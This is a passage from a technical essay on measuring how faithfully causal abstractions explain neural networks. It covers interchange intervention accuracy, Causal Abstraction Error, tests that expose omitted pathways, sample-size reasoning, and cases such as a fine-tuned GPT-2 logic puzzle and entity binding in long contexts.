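where the maximum runs over every input and every allowed intervention. (The original definition also picks the most favourable translation of outside circumstances, but for a network the alignment already fixes how inputs translate.) Setting $\alpha=0$ gives back exact abstraction.

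Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance to the researcher. For example, a researcher who cares about a model's third variable but not its fourth can give the fourth a weight of zero, so that mistakes about it don't count.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, raise two objections to letting researchers choose the distance. First, researchers must decide how important each high-level variable is, when they may have only just invented those variables and want to know whether they are any good. Second, someone who knows the intended use well enough to choose a distance could skip the comparison and test the simple model directly for that use. The second objection is weaker for neural networks than for climate models. A simple model of the Pacific that predicts El Niño has served its purpose, but an explanation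 of a network that solves the network's task may still be wrong about the network. The first objection does apply to neural networks, and is a reason to state the distance along with the score.

Beckers and colleagues also reject an older approach, which compares two causal models by counting the arrows on which their diagrams differ. The count treats every missing arrow the same, whether it matters a lot or hardly at all. A refinement counts the pairs of variables for which changing one affects the other differently in the two models. But it considers changes to only one variable at a time, so it misses differences that appear only when two variables are changed together.

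### What the worst case and the average can promise

A worst-case bound holds for every case. If the adder's error is at most 1, the network's answer is within 1 of the prediction for every base, source and swap. An engineer who relies on an explanation to rule something out needs this kind of bound.

The worst-case error is very hard to find for a language model. A computer can try every pair of inputs to the adder, but a researcher can only try a sample of the pairs for a language model, and the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The worst case is also uninformative when answers are either right or wrong, because, like the exact condition, it then treats a single failure the same as failure on every pair.

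Beckers and colleagues therefore offer gentler versions. One averages the error over inputs, weighted by how likely each is, and then takes the worst intervention:

$$\max_j\ \sum_x P(x)\,e(x,j).$$

Another measure replaces the average error with the probability that the error reaches some size $\beta$, which suits people who can tolerate small discrepancies but not serious ones. A further version also averages over the different ways to carry out the same high-level intervention. For example, one way to set a room to an average of 70°F is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. If the heater has a fan, that arrangement is extremely unlikely, so the measure can give it almost no weight.

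In the adder, a hundred source inputs give S = 9, since ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and the third digit can be anything. Each input produces its own activations to write into the network. A worst-case measure takes the largest error among the hundred, whereas an average depends on how often the researcher uses each input.

Beckers and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare boundary cases. This is reasonable for room temperature. But the games that broke emulators did so in such cases, for example by reading from memory addresses that don't exist, and their players would have objected to excluding them. In earlier work on exact abstraction, Beckers and Halpern also warned that some choices of probabilities can hide a significant difference between two models.

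The average error limits how often large errors can occur. If the average error is $\alpha$, then errors of size $\beta$ or more can make up at most a share $\alpha/\beta$ of the cases, because otherwise they alone would push the average above $\alpha$. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model can add only multiples of ten. If we round everything down to a multiple of ten, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds to 40, which gives an error of 10. The average error is 4.5, so errors of 10 or more can occur in at most 45% of cases.

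The high-level model's average error is 4.5. It is wrong by 10 on the 45% of sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, and right on the rest. Someone who knew this could say in advance which sums to trust, but nobody could work it out from the average alone.

The average also holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on. If 1% of swaps fail in testing and someone later uses the explanation only on the kind of input where they fail, the error rate will be 100%.

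Choosing an explanation by its average error can give a different result from choosing by its worst error, as a cholesterol example shows. Suppose that nine in ten people with a total cholesterol of one have high LDL and a true risk of 90%, while the tenth has high HDL and a true risk of 10%. A model that predicts 90% for everyone is wrong by 80 percentage points for one person in ten, so its average error is 8 points and its worst error is 80. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is always wrong by 40 points, so its average error is five times as large but its worst error is half as large. A researcher who compares explanations by average error will choose the first model.

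### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and colleagues put all these choices into one formula. A graded measure of faithfulness needs a function $\mathrm{Sim}$ that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$ that summarises the results. Counting the choice of input as part of the intervention $i$ again, the score is

$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

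If $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures similarity, the high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction when its score is above a chosen cutoff. The score can be the average similarity or the minimum, which gives a worst-case measure. Geiger and colleagues think the right combination of these choices depends on the situation. For safety reasons, some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation, while for others faithfulness matters less.

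Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one setting of this formula. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the two models give the same output and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{i\sim P}\big[\text{the network and the high-level model give the same output under } i\big].$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is popular largely because it is easy to compute and understand. A researcher draws a few thousand pairs of inputs, makes the corresponding swap in both models, and counts how often their outputs match. The sampling error is also easy to calculate, but it reflects only uncertainty about pairs drawn by the chosen rule.

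IIA measures only whether the output is correct. The exact condition also covers the intermediate variables, but IIA gives them a weight of zero, so a swap that should change two later variables but changes neither still counts as a success if the output is correct. IIA also doesn't measure how close the output was to changing. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the four-object task, the answer is "true" whenever one output neuron is larger than the other, however slightly, so a swap that almost reversed the answer scores the same as one that left a wide margin. Measures based on the probabilities that a network gives to its possible answers would detect the difference, and they fit the same formula.

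The other weak point is the choice of pairs. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap replaces activations with identical ones and changes nothing. IIA then becomes ordinary accuracy, which measures only how often the two models give the same answer without an intervention.

A milder version of this problem occurs whenever the base and the source differ but have the same value for the variable being tested. The high-level model then predicts no change in the output, so neurons that don't affect it pass the test. In the adder, this happens for about 7% of random pairs, which hardly matters. If the variable is true for half of all inputs and false for the rest, this happens for half of the pairs, and neurons with no effect can score 50%.

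### One network with several scores

Suppose that 90% of a network's inputs are of kind A and the other 10% are of kind B. A swap between two inputs succeeds if they are of the same kind and fails otherwise.

When a researcher draws bases and sources independently from the data, both are of kind A in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs and both are of kind B in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. IIA is therefore 0.82. If another researcher tests the same network, high-level model and alignment on a dataset in which the two kinds are equally common, IIA is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

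The other ways of combining errors also give different results. If each failed swap has an error of 1 and each successful swap has an error of 0, the results are as follows.

| How the errors are combined | Kinds split 90% and 10% | Kinds split 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all swaps (1 − IIA) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Average over base inputs, for the worst source | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Worst single swap | 1 | 1 |

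The middle row uses the measure from Beckers and colleagues that averages over inputs and takes the worst intervention. When B is rare, the worst intervention writes in activations from a B input, which fails on the 90% of bases that are of kind A. So this error falls when the two kinds become equally common, while the average error over all swaps rises. The worst case is total failure whether or not B is rare. Unlike the other two measures, it doesn't depend on the dataset and isn't lowered by swaps that succeed.

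A researcher could get an IIA of 1 by drawing only pairs of the same kind, or 0 by drawing only mixed pairs. Each score would be correct for the swaps tested, so a reader can't interpret "IIA = 0.82" without knowing the rule for drawing pairs.

Even with that rule, the reader can't tell from an IIA of 0.82 what is happening inside the network, because two different cases give the same score. The network might store the same variable in one form for A inputs and in another for B inputs. The explanation would then be sound within each kind of input and wrong only in assuming a common format. Or the chosen neurons might do nothing at all. Suppose the variable is true for every A input and false for every B input, and the network's answer depends on it. Swaps within a kind would then count as successes, because the high-level model predicts no change and none happens. Swaps between kinds would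 fail, because it predicts a change that doesn't happen.

A researcher can distinguish neurons that do nothing from a network with two formats by keeping only the input pairs for which the high-level model predicts that a swap will change the answer. Neurons that do nothing score zero on these pairs, but swaps in a network with two formats still succeed whenever both inputs are of the same kind.

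### When small errors build up

Explanations are often built in stages. A researcher might simplify a network, then simplify the result, and check each stage only against the one before. Rischel and Weichwald show that this approach can fail badly if the measure of error is unsuitable.

Their example is a model of a room with two air conditioners, each with a hundred settings, and a temperature scale from 1 to 100. A first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and a second removes the influence of the other. They use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the models' predictions when someone sets both air conditioners to 100. The first step has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39. The combined error is 1.52, well above the hoped-for maximum of 0.61, the sum of the two. The original model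 assigns a 39% chance to a temperature above the bottom of the scale, while the twice-simplified model assigns it almost no chance.

Rischel and Weichwald show that the total KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each step is arbitrarily small. This matters for interpretability, where KL divergence is also a common measure of error.

Rischel and Weichwald propose a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a coin flip chooses between two models and a result is drawn from the chosen one, the distance is the square root of the information that the result gives about which model it came from. It is 0 if the models are indistinguishable and 1 if a single result always reveals which model it came from. They define the error of an abstraction as the largest such distance over all interventions on the high-level model, and prove that when abstractions are applied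 in succession, the error of the combined abstraction is at most the sum of their errors. In the air conditioner example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined abstraction has an error of 0.37, within the limit of 0.42.

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour, and on the fact that later processing can't magnify a difference between two distributions. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Ordinary numerical distances do, but later processing can magnify them. Beckers and colleagues found the same problem when they combined approximation with exact abstraction. If an exact abstraction is followed by an approximation with error at most $\alpha$, the total error is at most $\alpha$. In the opposite order, it can reach $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the translation to the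 high level stretches a difference between two low-level states.

For a neural network, $k$ can be huge. The small AND network described earlier outputs "true" when its final number is above zero, so −0.01 and 0.01 give opposite answers even though they differ by only 0.02. A simplified copy of a network can therefore reproduce every activation to within a small margin and still give different answers from the original. Even an exact explanation of the copy can then be wrong about the original network's answers.

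Errors can also build up over time. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that a high-level model agrees with the network on 99% of single steps. If the failures are independent, the chance that the two agree on all of 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

If a high-level model matches the network on 99% of single steps, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that it matches on 10 steps in a row is about 0.90. To match on 100 steps in a row with a probability of 0.99, it would need to match on about 99.99% of single steps.

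Without independence, the only guarantee is the additive bound, which is uninformative here because a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps adds up to 100%. The chance of complete agreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0.99 if the same 1% of texts fail at every step, and 0 if every text fails at exactly one step.

Independence is a poor assumption for most networks, because failures tend to share a cause. An explanation that fails on legal text will make errors throughout a long contract, but may make none in a long recipe. More than 37% of runs will therefore have no errors. But one error can also cause others. Once the high-level model continues from a wrong token it predicted, the two models are processing different texts, whereas the 99% figure was measured with both on the same text. Resetting the high-level model to the network's actual text after every step avoids this,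 but the result then describes only one-step predictions. In some tasks, later steps also correct earlier errors, so the final answers agree even though the steps didn't.

### Is abstraction all or nothing?

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes the abstraction relation between a network and an interpretable causal model as a possible "gold standard" for interpretability. Few explanations of real networks satisfy the exact version of this relation. Geiger and colleagues themselves complain that its "all-or-nothing" character hinders a graded notion of faithfulness, which would be more useful in practice.

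The graded measures address part of the complaint. With them, a researcher can say that one imperfect explanation is better than another, or that an explanation has improved. A researcher can also make claims about a limited task, though these imply nothing about inputs outside it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines an η-faithful interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit (a subset of the network's components) and whose output is within η of the circuit's output on the inputs of a stated task.

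But the tolerance η has to be small enough to exclude some interpretations. Any interpretation that is faithful to within η is also faithful to within any larger number, and the same work points out that if η grows without limit, every interpretation fits every circuit. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from the word "approximate" unless they know the cutoff, which Geiger and colleagues leave to the user.

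A single score also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of partial success. An explanation can be slightly wrong on every input, or exactly right on some inputs and useless on others. The rule that adds multiples of ten and the explanation with an IIA of 0.82 are both of the second kind. For these, reporting where the explanation holds is more informative than averaging over all inputs, which is why Puyin and colleagues sort inputs by whether swaps between them succeed.

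Xia and Bareinboim suggest dividing up the questions instead of the inputs. They define agreement separately for each question, so a high-level model can be exactly right about some and wrong about others. Their example is a cancer drug taken in two doses. In the detailed model, the drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. The simplified model drops wealth and merges the doses into a single variable for whether the patient completed the treatment. In both models, about 85% of the patients who complete the treatment recover. If doctors made everyone complete it, the detailed model predicts that 50% would recover, while the simplified one still predicts 85%. The simplified model is therefore exact for an insurer predicting which patients will recover, but badly wrong for a health service deciding whether to give the drug to everyone.

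## Do these measures catch a wrong abstraction?

If an explanation of a language model has an error near zero, the explanation may be right, or the measure may have failed to detect what is wrong with it. Nobody has the correct explanation of a language model to compare it with, so researchers first need to test the measure on well-understood systems, using both correct explanations and ones they know are wrong.

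### Neuroscience's tools on a game processor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, similarly applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to the 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated them as an animal's behaviours.

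Engineers describe the 6502 processor as a set of modules. A decoder interprets each instruction, registers hold values, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. A method that works should recover something like this description.

The first experiment disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped only some of the games, because each transistor does a small job, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games require while starting up. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

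Other analyses used recordings of the chip's activity without changing it. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting that brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic). In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered the chip's clock and its read/write signal, but this explains little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

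The methods failed partly because starting a game uses many functions at once, so no experiment isolated a single function. The methods also produced patterns without a hypothesis about the modules. Jonas and Kording thought that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could propose it. They recommended testing methods of analysis on processors, and *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) later did so with the same simulated chip and games. The study disturbed single transistors to establish which transistors affect which others, then used the results to train and check a method for finding causes.

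### Ten systems with accepted explanations

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed structure to test, which is where Jonas and Kording left off. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) examined whether the available measures are good enough to test one. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, each with a high-level model that specialists accept, and made wrong versions of those models by hand.

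| Low-level system | Accepted high-level model | One of the wrong versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 particles | Ideal gas law or a refinement of it | Gas too dense for the law |
| Individual predators and prey | Standard population equations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast |
| Particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation | No diffusion |
| Vibrating two-dimensional lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
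| Simulated magnet | Simple lattice model of magnetism | Coupling between atoms doubled |
| Transformer compiled from a program | The sorting program itself | Ranks reversed |
| Gene network of a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Gene read from cells that aren't neighbours |
| Two-bit adder, wire by wire | Arithmetic on whole numbers | OR in place of exclusive or |
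| Half-adder, as transistor voltages | Logic gates | OR in place of exclusive or |
| 6502 processor | Simulation at a higher level | One bit of the accumulator stuck at 0 |

As the table shows, an explanation can be wrong because of its rules or its alignment, or because someone applies it to a system or regime it doesn't fit. Méloux and colleagues also added random noise to most of the systems.

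They simulated the 6502 at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions, and compared each pair of levels. All three comparisons use only the values in the registers and status flags, so a good score doesn't mean that a measure has recovered the decoder or the arithmetic unit. The fault is also easy to find because it affects the accumulator's top bit, which is 1 in half of the accumulator's 256 possible values.

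The benchmark covers more than thirty measures in four families. Observational measures compare outputs, and functional measures compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic measures include tests of whether a simple classifier can predict a high-level variable from the system's internal state. Causal measures intervene on internal variables.

Méloux and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, then required a measure to assign at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a wrong one. They based these cutoffs on the benchmark's own results, so the cutoffs may not suit other systems. Measures of causal abstraction best separated correct explanations from wrong ones and applied to the widest range of systems. Several functional and information-theoretic measures assigned high errors even to correct explanations. At least one of these results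 may be unfair, since Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they computed Sobol indices, a functional measure, from too few samples on several systems.

### Disturbing what the explanation leaves out

The measure they propose is the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the notation used so far, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big],$$

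the average distance between the two models' results over interventions $i$ drawn by a rule $P$. This is another case of the general formula from Geiger and colleagues, with distance in place of similarity. CAE differs from interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) mainly in its choice of interventions. Instead of copying values from another run, CAE draws them at random from a variable's whole range, often for several variables at once, and writes matching values into both models. It can also compare intermediate variables as well as the output.

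One way to draw the interventions is top-down, by choosing high-level values and then finding a low-level state that translates to them. The other is bottom-up, by choosing low-level values and translating them upwards.

The rule $P$ also covers the parts of the system that the alignment omits. An explanation of a neural network usually maps a few groups of neurons and implies that the others don't matter for the behaviour being explained. Swaps between mapped variables don't test that claim, so CAE adds a dummy variable that stands for everything omitted. When the dummy is selected for a test, the software makes the planned changes to the mapped variables, overwrites the omitted ones with random values, and runs the system. The high-level model's prediction doesn't depend on the omitted variables, so the error rises if overwriting them changes the system's result.

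The case that Méloux and colleagues call an XOR leak shows why this matters. The high-level model is a chain in which $X$ determines $M$ and $M$ determines $Y$, with every variable equal to 0 or 1. The low-level system computes

$$m=x,\qquad y=m\ \text{OR}\ (a\ \text{XOR}\ b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are omitted variables. XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. In ordinary runs $a$ and $b$ are both 0, so the bracket is 0 and $y=m$. Setting $m$ to 0 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives 1, as the explanation predicts. A researcher could run every possible swap of $m$ and get an IIA of 100%.

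Now set $a$ and $b$ at random.

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | $y$ when $m=0$ | $y$ when $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation predicts 0 throughout the $m=0$ column, which is wrong in two of the four rows. It is right throughout the last column. If $m$ is 0 half the time, a quarter of these tests expose the leak. However, switching both omitted variables from 0 to 1 together would not expose the leak, because they would still be equal.

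### Six controlled failures

The XOR leak is one of six small systems that Méloux and colleagues built with specific faults. The wrong explanation of each system agrees with its ordinary behaviour. None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic measures detected the faults consistently.

In the first case, a predator–prey model omits a food resource $r$ that multiplies the final number of prey by $1+\gamma r$. The omission makes no difference as long as $r$ stays at 0, because the factor is then 1. The second case is the XOR leak.

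The third explanation has a wrong intermediate value and a second error that cancels it. The system computes $m=2x$ and then $z=m+3$, while the explanation computes $m=3x$ and then $z=\tfrac{2}{3}m+3$. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The system's source value is $m=10$, which gives an output of 13. The explanation's source value is $m=15$, which also gives 13, so the error doesn't lower IIA. CAE instead sets $m$ to the same value in both. With $m=10$, the system still returns 13, but the explanation returns about 9.7.

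The fourth and sixth concern whether $m$ affects $y$. In the fourth, the system computes both $m=2x+1$ and $y=3x+2$ directly from the input, but the explanation computes $y$ from $m$, as $y=1.5m+0.5$. With the same base and source, swapping $m$ leaves the system's output at 5, while the explanation predicts 17. The sixth reverses the two models, so the system returns 17 and the explanation predicts 5.

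In the fifth, $m$ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but natural inputs produce only 0 and 2. The correct rule outputs 1 when $m$ is at least 2, and the wrong rule outputs 1 when $m$ is at least 1. The two rules disagree only at $m=1$, which natural inputs never produce.

| Failure | IIA, worked out from the equations | CAE without the test of omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden resource | Misses | Misses | Detects |
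| 2. XOR leak | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| 3. Wrong intermediate value | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| 4. Spurious mediator | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| 5. Unreachable states | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| 6. Wrong causal direction | Detects | Detects | Detects |

The IIA column differs from the published result. Méloux and colleagues report that IIA detected the fourth and fifth failures and missed the sixth. But they describe IIA as copying values from actual runs. By that description, it should miss the fifth failure, because those values can't include $m=1$, and detect the sixth, because the swap gives 17 against 5. They may have exchanged the last two labels, or their software may carry out the swaps differently from the description. Either way, IIA misses four of the six failures.

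Here, a measure "detects" a wrong explanation if its scores for that explanation differ statistically from its scores for the correct one. Méloux and colleagues tested this by scoring each explanation 100 times. A researcher with only one explanation of a real network has no known correct explanation to compare it with, and must rely on a cutoff score.

### When the disturbance itself does damage

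The test of omitted parts can also make a correct explanation look worse. In the unreachable-states case, random values in the omitted variables sometimes pushed the system into the region where the two rules disagree. This raised the correct explanation's error and made it harder to tell from the wrong one.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a related problem in tests of circuits. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals from outside it and checking how well the output matches the full network's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see whether the one with the better score also better reproduced the network's answers on new prompts. They used ten small networks with known mechanisms and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits. On those four tasks, with replacement signals taken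 from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the automated method used to find the circuits.

The losses in those pairs were small, averaging one or two percentage points of agreement. Replacing the signals with zeros did more harm. In a year-comparison task, the share of wrong choices rose from 4% to 53% for circuits that Geng and colleagues had deliberately edited, and the average loss was about 26 points. They then took 100 wrong choices from the automated methods and tried restoring up to 50 different selections of the network's original signals for each. In 96 cases, a selection reversed the choice and also worked on new prompts. The replacement signals had evidently disrupted the components under test.

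Geng and colleagues judge circuits by the answers the circuits give, which doesn't prove that the better circuit has the right mechanism. Their result is still a reason for caution when applying CAE to a trained network. For continuous variables, CAE replaces the omitted parts with Gaussian noise, which may be unlike anything the network normally produces. A high error could then come from either a real hidden path or the noise.

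The benchmark offers little evidence on this point because most of its ten systems omit nothing, so the test has nothing to disturb in them. Méloux and colleagues name the gene network and the wire-level adder as exceptions, but they also describe the adder as omitting nothing. The evidence for the test therefore comes mainly from the controlled failures.

They also acknowledge broader limits. All their high-level models are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't cover explanations that involve chance. They made every alignment by hand, and CAE only scores the alignment it receives, so a sufficiently contrived one could still pass. The systems are idealised, and the choice of wrong versions is open to debate. The transformer is the only neural network among the ten, and a compiler called Tracr produced its weights by translating a written program exactly, so the network has none of the irregularities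 that training produces.

Within these limits, CAE behaves like a graded measure. For a thin gas, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02. The error rose steadily with density and approached 1 when the gas was about nine times as dense. A refined law that allows for the size and attraction of the particles stayed accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law, and it scored better on CAE at intermediate densities.

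### How many tests it takes

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for CAE to distinguish the wrong explanation from the correct one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisy.

Another experiment shows that this number depends on how often the wrong explanation disagrees with the transformer. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, starting from 0 for the smallest. Their wrong explanation gives the first item the highest rank whenever it is the smallest. For the list (1, 4, 2), the transformer gives the first item rank 0 and the explanation gives it rank 2, but for (3, 1, 4) they agree. In a random list of $\ell$ different items, the first is the smallest with probability $1/\ell$, so the error appears less often in longer lists. Méloux and colleagues calculated that detecting it 95% of the time takes about $2.5\ell$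 interventions, and their measurements closely matched this.

The same reasoning applies to any error that appears in a fraction $p$ of tests. One test misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

To keep this below a chosen risk $\beta$, a researcher needs about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{p}$$

tests. For a 5% risk, that is $3/p$. The exact formula gives 5 tests for lists of two items and 44 for lists of fifteen, so the multiplier rises from 2.5 towards 3 as the error becomes rarer. An error in one test out of 100 takes about 300 tests to find, and an error in one out of a million takes about three million. The size of the network doesn't affect the number of tests, although each test costs more on a larger network.

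By the same rule, $n$ tests without a failure exclude, at 95% confidence, only errors more common than about $3/n$. After thirty such tests, the abstraction could still be wrong in nearly one case in ten. The benchmark needed so few interventions because most of its errors are common.

The fraction $p$ depends on how the researcher chooses the tests. If none of the tests disturb the omitted variables, $p$ is 0 for the XOR leak, and no number of tests will reveal the leak. If half of the tests disturb those variables, $p$ is one eighth and 23 tests are enough.

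*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and shows that too narrow a choice of tests can certify a wrong explanation. Its method starts with many candidate explanations and runs only interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree. Once they all agree, it certifies them, on the assumption that the truth was among the original candidates. The paper tests the method on image classifiers in which one digit determines which of two others the network reads. In some of these networks, the unit that every candidate treated as the selector had no effect, because the network selected through a separate path. The candidates were all wrong about that unit in the same way, so the method never tested it. When the method allowed the largest interventions, 97% of the runs that included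 interventions on the unit ended with a false certificate. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of those certificates, which is about what the formula predicts for an error rate of 6%.

The $1/p$ rule applies when a correct explanation never fails, so a single failure is enough to reject a wrong one. But approximate explanations of trained networks do fail. Suppose an explanation fails 10% of tests for reasons the researcher has already accepted, and an unknown error adds another 1%. The researcher then has to distinguish a failure rate of 11% from one of 10%. Chance variation in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so the number needed grows with $1/p^2$ instead of $1/p$. Detecting the extra error 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 10,000 tests, compared with 300 if the explanation were otherwise exact.

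## Which inputs expose the errors?

An error that affects one test in a hundred takes about 300 random tests to find, but if all the failures occur in a class of inputs where half the tests fail, five tests from that class are enough. So it helps to know which classes to try. An input regime is a class of inputs that share a property that affects how the network computes its answer, such as long lists or sentences that repeat a name. Explanations have failed in several regimes for reasons that researchers have partly worked out, and those reasons suggest where to look in other networks.

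### Variables that usually agree

An explanation can name the wrong variable and still pass most tests if the wrong variable usually has the same value as the right one. Puyin and colleagues built a clear example by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, on a logic puzzle. Each input is a row of six tokens. Call $o_1$ the statement that the third and fifth tokens differ, $o_2$ the statement that the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ the statement that the second and fourth match. The right answer is

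$$o_5=(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3,$$

which is true if $o_1$ and $o_2$ both hold, or if $o_3$ holds. The network learned to answer correctly 99.7% of the time.

Puyin and colleagues deliberately began with an incomplete high-level model whose only variable was the final answer, $o_5$. Distributed alignment search found a place partway through the network that seemed to hold $o_5$, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78, but that place holds only $o_3$. Inputs that make the conjunction $o_1\wedge o_2$ false can't distinguish the two variables, because $o_3$ and $o_5$ then have the same value.

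Suppose the conjunction and $o_3$ are both false for the base input, so its answer is "false". For the source input, the conjunction is true and $o_3$ is false, so its answer is "true". Copying the activations from the source would change the base's answer to "true" if they held $o_5$. But they carry only the source's value of $o_3$, which is also false, so the answer stays "false".

A swap fails when the base and source differ in the conjunction and $o_3$ is false in the source. If each of the three statements is true half the time, the conjunction is true for a quarter of inputs, so the base and source differ in it for $2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$ of pairs. In half of those pairs, $o_3$ is false in the source. The failure rate is then 3/16, or 19%, so a place that held $o_3$ perfectly would score 0.81 as a candidate for $o_5$. That is close to the measured 0.78, so the confusion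 of $o_3$ with $o_5$ explains most of the error.

Puyin and colleagues' method, bucketing, finds such patterns from the swaps themselves, so they didn't need to know any of this in advance. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the explanation rather than the network. They then try every pair of inputs in both directions, and join two inputs with a line only if both swaps have the predicted effect. The resulting graph shows which inputs are interchangeable.

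Next they search the graph for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have a line between them. The search is approximate, because finding the largest fully joined group takes too long in a big graph. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, repeatedly adds the input that leaves the group most densely joined, and stops when any addition would bring the group below 98%. They keep the largest group found and can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Finally, they train a classifier to predict an input's group from its properties, so that the division also covers inputs nobody has paired up.

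On the logic puzzle, the search put the inputs with a false conjunction in one group and those with a true conjunction in another. Swaps nearly always succeed within each group and often fail between them. The high score is informative only for the false-conjunction group, where $o_3$ decides the answer, so a swap can change the answer and the network can get the change wrong. In the other group, the answer is "true" whatever $o_3$ is, so the high-level model predicts no change for any swap within the group, and even activations that had no effect on the output would pass.

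The division showed that the explanation lacked a variable for the conjunction $o_1\wedge o_2$. Puyin and colleagues added one, found a near-perfect alignment for it at another token in the same layer, and repeated the procedure to break it into $o_1$ and $o_2$. Output tests can't distinguish $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$ from $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$, because the two formulas give the same answer on every input, but the evidence favours the first, which has the conjunction as its intermediate step.

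### Crowded contexts

Ordinary language models confuse variables in the same way, and long lists expose the problem. To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model must connect pie with Ann. The prevailing explanation was that the network finds the position of the group that mentions pie, here the second, and retrieves the person from that position. Studies with two or three groups supported this explanation.

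The explanation looked complete with so few groups, but in *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested it on lists of up to 20 groups and considered two other ways the network could find the answer. A lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to the answer word. In a normal run all three lead to the same word, so ordinary prompts can't show which mechanism the network uses.

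Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of prompts that separate the three. In one example, the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token from the source run into the base run, just before the network retrieves the answer.

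| What the copied activations carry | Where it leads in the base prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position ("the second group") | Joe's group | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | Ann's group | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("pie") | The word itself | pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tim's group, as before | tea |

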